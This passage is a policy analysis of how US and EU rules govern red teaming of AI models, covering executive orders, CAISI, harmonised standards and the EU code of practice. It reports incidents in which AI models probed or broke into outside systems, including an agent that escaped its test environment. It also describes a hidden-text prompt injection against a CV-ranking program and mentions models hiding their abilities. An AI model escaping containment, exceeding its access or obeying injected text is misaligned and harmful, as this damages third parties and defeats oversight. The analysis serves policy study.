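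Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of computing thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that companies had given the Commerce Department their red-team test results by October 2024.

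### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation ended the order's instruction to collect red-team results and its instruction for NIST to write guidelines.

The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the order. A second order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directed officials to look for actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. When NIST (2025) updated its page on the misuse draft on 4 February, it still invited comments until 15 March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a later company blog post (Werner, 2024), described the draft as an active project in August 2025, by which time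 no federal reporting duty depended on it.

The Defense Production Act was unchanged, so a future president could demand red-team results again without asking Congress, and a later president could end the demands just as easily.

The administration also kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it continued to test models, including ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not require the results to be made public and did not cover all frontier developers. CAISI has no power to make companies follow its testing advice. Federal guidance can still gain legal force through state laws, some of which cite NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risk.

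### Secret tests and voluntary access

The Trump administration ordered its own assessment scheme on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

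A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier version of the executive order had a 90-day review, and industry leaders reportedly wanted 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The final order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

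Biden's order relied on public guidelines that NIST had not yet written, while Trump's relies on a classified benchmark that may never be published. Secrecy helps keep the test out of training data, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the test is any good or whether the NSA has kept it current. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the interim rule of 2023 also covered biological weapons and self-replication.

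The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Independent assessment seems a sensible compromise for red teaming as well, because specialists could check a secret test without revealing its contents. However, it would take time, and the access period is only 30 days.

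The Congressional Research Service says voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies may still feel pressure to take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how extensive a government apparatus it creates. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that refuses a voluntary review therefore can't be sure the government won't intervene.

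### The September 2026 accord

In September 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission, including US government websites in OpenAI's case. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. On 28 September, citing safety concerns, the company announced that it was cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its latest model. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

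On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and staff with enough authority to oversee them. They also promised that an independent external auditor would check whether the controls work and that a board committee would review the auditor's reports. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the assessment requirements as broad and reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

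Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name one person and a committee of about ten to oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The accord does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". For red teaming, the most useful promise is the external auditor, but an auditor needs a standard to audit against. If a company's own controls require only an afternoon of testing, an auditor could truthfully report that those controls are working.

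Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Competitors who police each other take a legal risk. Earlier that month, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, claiming they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in development. A testing standard set by statute would not depend on an agreement between rivals.

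### A bill to make CAISI permanent

Some members of Congress want to protect CAISI by statute while keeping its standards voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would evaluate frontier systems under voluntary agreements with developers, support and publish voluntary testing standards for those systems, and study whether companies adopt the standards and what prevents them from doing so. It would have 180 days to define "frontier system" and would update the definition as needed.

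The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI received up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill also lets the centre use special hiring powers for only 15 technical experts.

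If the bill became law, a president could not abolish the centre by executive order. However, the director could weaken or withdraw the standards, and the law would expire after five years. The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, but not independent testers or the public.

The bill gives the centre no power to make or enforce rules. It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information about it that a developer shared with the centre. This would encourage companies to be open with CAISI. But if CAISI's testers found that a model's safeguards were easy to bypass, a state regulator apparently could not act on information the developer had supplied for that test. Other bills in Congress would make federal testing standards mandatory.

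### Whether guidance should mature first

The NIST drafts give good reasons to be careful about binding rules. In December 2023, NIST was still asking what a red team should look like, and 13 months later its institute still called the methods nascent. A law requiring companies to follow the July 2024 draft would have bound them to a text that its own writers revised within six months. OSHA's hurried adoption of standards in 1971 shows how long such mistakes can last. Voluntary guidance can also recommend a promising method before it is proven, because companies face no penalty if the method fails.

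However, people who want to wait until guidance is mature need a way to tell when it is. One test might be whether two competent teams using it on the same model reach similar conclusions. Without such a test, legislators could wait indefinitely, since the methods change every few months. Guidance also improves only if developers use it and share what they learn, and a voluntary scheme lets the least careful developers stay out.

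Companies can also ignore their own employees. Lau and colleagues recount a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Guidelines would not necessarily have changed that decision, but a statutory duty would have given the employees a stronger basis for their objections. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 showed how quickly a duty without its own statute can disappear, since the president could end it without a vote in Congress.

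Revocability is useful because an elected president can correct a predecessor's mistake without waiting for Congress. But the reporting duty did not depend on settled testing methods. Companies reported their red-team results under the interim rule while NIST was still drafting its guidance, because a developer can describe what it tested and found before experts agree on the best method. Congress could enact such a duty now and give NIST or another agency a deadline for adding minimum requirements. If the agency missed the deadline, the duty would continue, and only another act of Congress could remove it.

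## European standards for high-risk AI systems

Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report test results "based on" guidance that NIST had not yet written. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also relies on unfinished standards, but on a larger scale. It sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to private standards bodies, which had completed only one standard by October 2026.

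Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan. A recruitment tool therefore has to meet the high-risk requirements even if it runs on a small model. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

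Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated many products by writing "essential requirements" into law, such as the level of safety a toy must reach, and leaving private bodies to work out the technical details in harmonised standards. The Commission requests these standards from CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications). If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

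As with the FDA's list, a company may show compliance without following the standard, and a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has approved it. Unlike the FDA, which chooses among existing standards, the Commission orders new ones to fit a particular law. These should match the law better, but companies have no standard to follow until they are ready.

### From Article 15 to the Official Journal

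Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the systems do. The article lists several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake, and requires measures against them "where appropriate".

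Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and one applicant adds white text on a white background to her CV, telling the program to put her first. Article 15 covers this attack but doesn't specify how many such attacks the company must try before selling the program, who should try them, or how often they may succeed. Article 9 requires companies to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't give numbers, which a harmonised standard could provide.

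The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 it replaced that request with one that matched the adopted text and included Article 15. The two bodies had already set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who are now working on a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft). The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in a February 2026 reply that seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. They advise on the law and point out problems but don't vote or write the text.

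Once the experts finish a draft, CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment through their national members, who then hold a formal vote. The public could comment on prEN 18282 until 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), so the experts still had to address the comments and the draft still had to pass the vote.

After the vote, the Commission's AI Office will assess the standard with help from the Commission's research centre, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

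This checklist suits testing a toy for lead better than red teaming. Two skilled teams would attack the recruitment program in different ways and might well reach different results. A rule like DORA's, which requires a manager with five years' experience, might fail the checklist because it concerns the testers and not the product. The committee could more easily satisfy the checklist with a fixed list of attacks and a maximum success rate, but companies would then train their programs against the list, so the standard may go out of date faster than one that is harder to approve.

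If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision publishing the reference. Parliament or a member state can then object that the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, and the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. They could also object if a new attack made the standard inadequate. A company that followed the standard would keep its presumption of conformity until the Commission acted.

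### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and then a second deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service has since updated. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

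The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The European Commission found that the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act, which addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and that it serves a different purpose. Companies that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 therefore could not rely on it to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, which weakens the argument that one private standard can serve many countries.

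Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November, would postpone them and tie the new start date to the availability of standards. The duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support from harmonised standards, common specifications or guidelines. If the Commission made no such decision, they would still begin on a final date.

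Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, removed the link to standards and kept the final dates. The European Union's resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

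| Type of system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

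The Commission's version would have given companies time to study the standards before they had to comply, and it would have let the duties start earlier if the committee had worked quickly. But nobody could have planned for a start date that depended on a future decision. Experts whose employers had to comply would also have had a reason to work slowly, since this could have delayed the start until as late as the final date.

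When legal duties begin on fixed dates, a late standard hurts the companies that wanted one, because they must comply without it. That gives them a reason to help finish it. But the EU has already postponed the dates once, and companies could instead ask it to do so again.

The postponement also has effects beyond 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems with listed uses already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. The recruitment program could therefore stay on sale, unchanged, without ever meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Orrick adds that the Commission must now request standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws. These should save companies work later, but they give the standards bodies more to write.

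The same regulation created a duty that takes effect whether or not a standard is ready. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the regulation's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The introduction also says that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance. Legislators thus relied on an open-ended term for an urgent and fairly narrow harm, but gave companies 16 more months to prepare for Article 15.

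### The first standard and the missing tests

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, as the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, a Commission decision in the Official Journal gave it legal effect from 14 October. The whole process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request, but only four months of that fell between the end of the vote and the presumption of conformity.

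The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Among other things, the provider must write down how it tests a system before, during and after development, and how often. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

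If the company with the recruitment program followed EN 18286, that would show it had an orderly process for planning tests and recording the results, but not that the program could resist hidden instructions.

The standards that could say more about testing were at various stages in July 2026, according to Danish Standards:

| Subject | Draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public comment until 30 July |
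| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public comment until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public comment until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Experts dealing with comments before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, public comment expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, public comment expected in September |

The cybersecurity draft is most relevant to the kinds of attack Article 15 describes, and the risk management draft is most relevant to the general duty to test. The European Parliament reports that all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development on 21 October. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead refers their developers to a code of practice.

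### Common specifications

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called "common specifications". A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. The Commission may write them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or don't sufficiently protect fundamental rights. It may do so only if it also expects no suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. A company that departs from the common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard later covers the same requirements, the Commission repeals the corresponding specifications.

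Although the standards bodies had missed both deadlines, the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications. It wanted to keep supporting the committee, whose standards would reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It might issue guidance in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance could help a company interpret Article 15, but it would not give the company a presumption of conformity.

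The fallback therefore put little pressure on the committee. The Commission would need more staff to write a cybersecurity test from scratch than to comment on someone else's draft, and it would face the same technical questions that have delayed the experts. A legislature that wants a credible fallback for red teaming would need to pay for people who can write it, and perhaps set a deadline for them to start.

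### Two rulings on private standards

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). A builder in Dublin had used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre. The floors cracked, and the builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, arguing among other things that the rock did not meet a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a standard that a private body had written.

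In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016), a dispute over rock supplied for a building, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard forms part of EU law. A private body writes the text, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and publishes the reference, and legislation gives it legal effects. The court also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was fit for purpose under ordinary sales law. A company that followed a harmonised standard for red teaming might still lose a customer's lawsuit.

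The ruling made the Commission more careful. The Commission says it wrote guidance for officials who check standards and moved the references from the Official Journal's notices series to its legislation series. It also accepts a duty of "detailed monitoring", but says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them. Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that fought ASTM in the American courts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because citizens must have free access to EU law. Unlike the American cases, which depended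 on an exception to copyright, this one concerned the public's right to documents held by an EU institution.

The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It says it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, someone could ask the Commission for EN 18286 but not for the records of how the committee wrote it. Even drafts open to public comment can cost money. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry for the draft of EN 18286, lists prices from €149.80.

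The distinction is legally clear, but it hides decisions that outsiders might want to question. For example, if an early draft of a cybersecurity standard required testing by independent attackers and the final version didn't, readers of the final version could not tell who had objected or why.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, studied national bodies that work on AI standards and found that 56% of their experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests (Euronews, 2025). It also raised concerns about the committee's reliance on ISO standards, because small companies, academics and civil society have less say at ISO.

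The Commission cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group started in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two sets of figures cover different groups of people, so both can be true. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" could be a consultant with clients in the industry.

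Unions, consumer groups, environmentalists and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation that follows the committee's work. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status. They can comment on drafts, but the formal vote belongs to the national bodies.

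In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the organisations that take part. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, and pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing the names and employers of other participants.

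The Commission defended industry's involvement, saying that the standards need technical expertise and that companies will be their main users. It rejected the expert-group rules, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing the names of experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

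*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer federation BEUC, argues that standards bodies, even better balanced ones, should not define ethical values and fundamental rights, and that legislators should keep that task from them. This is hard to do under Article 15, because the seemingly technical choice of how often the recruitment program may follow a hidden instruction also determines how many honest applicants lose their place to someone who cheated.

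Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for writing measures this important to EU law should be transparent, and she made several suggestions, which she announced two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

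The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own procedures. The Commission has some leverage because it decides what its requests contain. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. A future request could presumably ask for the experts' affiliations too, though CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request.

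## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems have until December 2027 to meet Article 15, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had a legal duty to test them since 2 August 2025. Article 55 of the AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, including red teaming. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, for example by endangering public health or security.

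It is hard for a red-teaming method to be both "standardised" and "state of the art", because it would probably be out of date by the time it became a standard. The European Commission has not requested harmonised standards for these models, so a code of practice published on 10 July 2025 explains what developers should do. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission, only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55.

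### What signing does for a developer

Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can point to the code to show that it meets Article 55, but the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore accept that a developer had followed the code and still find its testing inadequate.

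AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that choose another method. Article 55 still binds companies that refuse to sign. They may show compliance in other ways, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but they have to persuade the AI Office that their method is good enough.

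### What the chapter means by "state of the art"

The chapter defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice and means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". If a university team publishes a much better way to find jailbreaks and no developer uses it yet, the method isn't best practice, but it may already be state of the art. As under the stricter German formulas, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that it does what its competitors do.

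Most of the testing requirements call for "at least" the state of the art. Under the chapter's introduction, developers may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. They must keep track of why they chose a method and explain the choice to the AI Office on request.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other systemic risks, so the duty can cover new dangers without an amendment.

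The chapter lists red teaming as an optional method for evaluating models, alongside question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. But evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and developers must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking. They must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it to justify a release.

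Testers must try to bring out everything a model can do, which the chapter calls "elicitation". They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios and give the model tools like those its users will have. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with these rules. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests and five attempts at a task in weapons tests.

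### Skill, time, computing power and access

| Resource | What testers should have |
|---|---|
| Skill | Technical expertise and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, a widely used evaluation method they designed, or three years' relevant work |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases |
| Computing power | Enough for long tests, parallel tests and repeats |
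| Access | Where appropriate, the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Where appropriate, the model's instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results |

These are less binding than the numbers in DORA. The chapter calls the qualifications "indicative" and gives the 20 days as an example, so a developer can depart from either if it has a good reason. In a new field, testers can substitute equivalent experience for the three years.

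The AI Office can still compare the length of a test with the 20 days. The four private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6 had more than a month. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 would have been slightly too short, and UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been far too short if no other outside team had tested the model.

### When outsiders must test

Developers must test a model themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially or operationally and the developer does not control their conclusions. They must have expertise in the risk, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

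A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out, and the developer must know it well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This exception saves effort on small variants of a tested model. But if both models score near the top of a benchmark, equal scores don't show that they are equally dangerous. The chapter therefore requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for this comparison too.

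The second exception applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets developers release a dangerous model that no outsider has tested.

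Outside testing also continues after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

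### One release under these rules

Suppose a signatory plans to release Model B, its most capable model so far, on Monday 1 March 2027. While training the model, it runs quick automated tests at points set in advance. These tests don't have to meet the detailed requirements. In November it publishes a call for outside evaluators. Its own team and an outside team then test the model for 20 business days, from 18 January to 12 February. By 15 February, two weeks before release, the company must have approved its "framework", the document that explains how it assesses risks and which risks it considers acceptable.

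The outside team finds a jailbreak that makes Model B help plan attacks on power stations. The company compares this result with the limits in its framework, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment, which would probably delay the release. If the risk is within the limits, it can release the model and explain why. The chapter requires measurable limits but lets each developer choose them, so two companies could make different decisions about the same fault.

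By 1 March the company must send the AI Office a report on the model. The report contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the resources the testers had, and any available reports from the outside team. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 March, provided it sends its main reasons for the release straight away. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

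In May the company wants to let Model B operate customers' computers. This would materially change what the model can do, so the company must complete a new assessment first. In June a university publishes a much better testing method. If the method gives the company reasonable grounds to think its case for releasing Model B no longer holds, the company must reassess the model and update its report within a reasonable time. OSHA's forklift rule has no comparable mechanism.

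If Model B is still one of the company's most capable models, an updated report is due by 1 September even without such an event. The company can skip this update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the nine-month drafting of the safety chapter, according to the experts' statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Booth and Woolslayer write in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that drafting the whole code involved 13 lead experts and more than 1,000 participants.

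Four working groups discussed successive drafts of the code, and participants could comment on the third until 30 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission offered separate workshops to model developers and to representatives of national governments. The working groups' chairs also planned workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build products on these models.

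Companies with a commercial interest in the outcome also took part. Booth and Woolslayer work for HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding security faults. They say the final text reflects many of the company's recommendations, which included red teaming and bug bounties. Such programmes do find real faults, but HackerOne also gains customers if developers adopt them.

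The third draft dropped performance indicators and made the reporting requirements more precise instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten.

The rule on outside testing also changed. As The Decoder reported, the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final version no longer names the AI Office. It covers evaluators' qualifications and resources in more detail, which makes developers' duty clearer, but it also contains the two exceptions, which give them clearer ways to avoid that duty.

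### Keeping the code current

The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. The code's third draft had an appendix recommending how to review it. The final safety chapter has neither that appendix nor a review date, so its text could stay the same for years.

Much of the updating happens without a new version of the code. Each signatory must reassess its own framework at least every 12 months and keep it at the state of the art. According to the European Commission, signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that tries to get them to apply the code consistently. The chapter says signatories should interpret it in line with AI Office guidance. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of one of the vaguer commitments,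 with a checklist for assigning responsibility for risks inside a company. Guidance like this can appear quickly, but it may change what developers do without the public consultation that shaped the code.

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel helps develop evaluation methods and can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office can then decide whether to investigate. Under the code, signatories must consider relevant information from the panel when they list possible risks. This gives the panel some influence on what developers test for, but it can't order a test or amend the code.

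### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not. Signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. It said that signing could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Meta thereby avoided commitments such as giving outside evaluators free access, but it still has to meet Article 55. The AI Office may well judge Meta's testing against the code too, since no harmonised standard exists.

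### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, require changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if those fail.

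Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company can also be fined for blocking an evaluation, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU lacked this power earlier in the year, when it spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).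 The code uses words such as "adequate" on these matters, so the answers could help the office decide what those words require. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The first dispute concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked the companies for more documents after finding the ones they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

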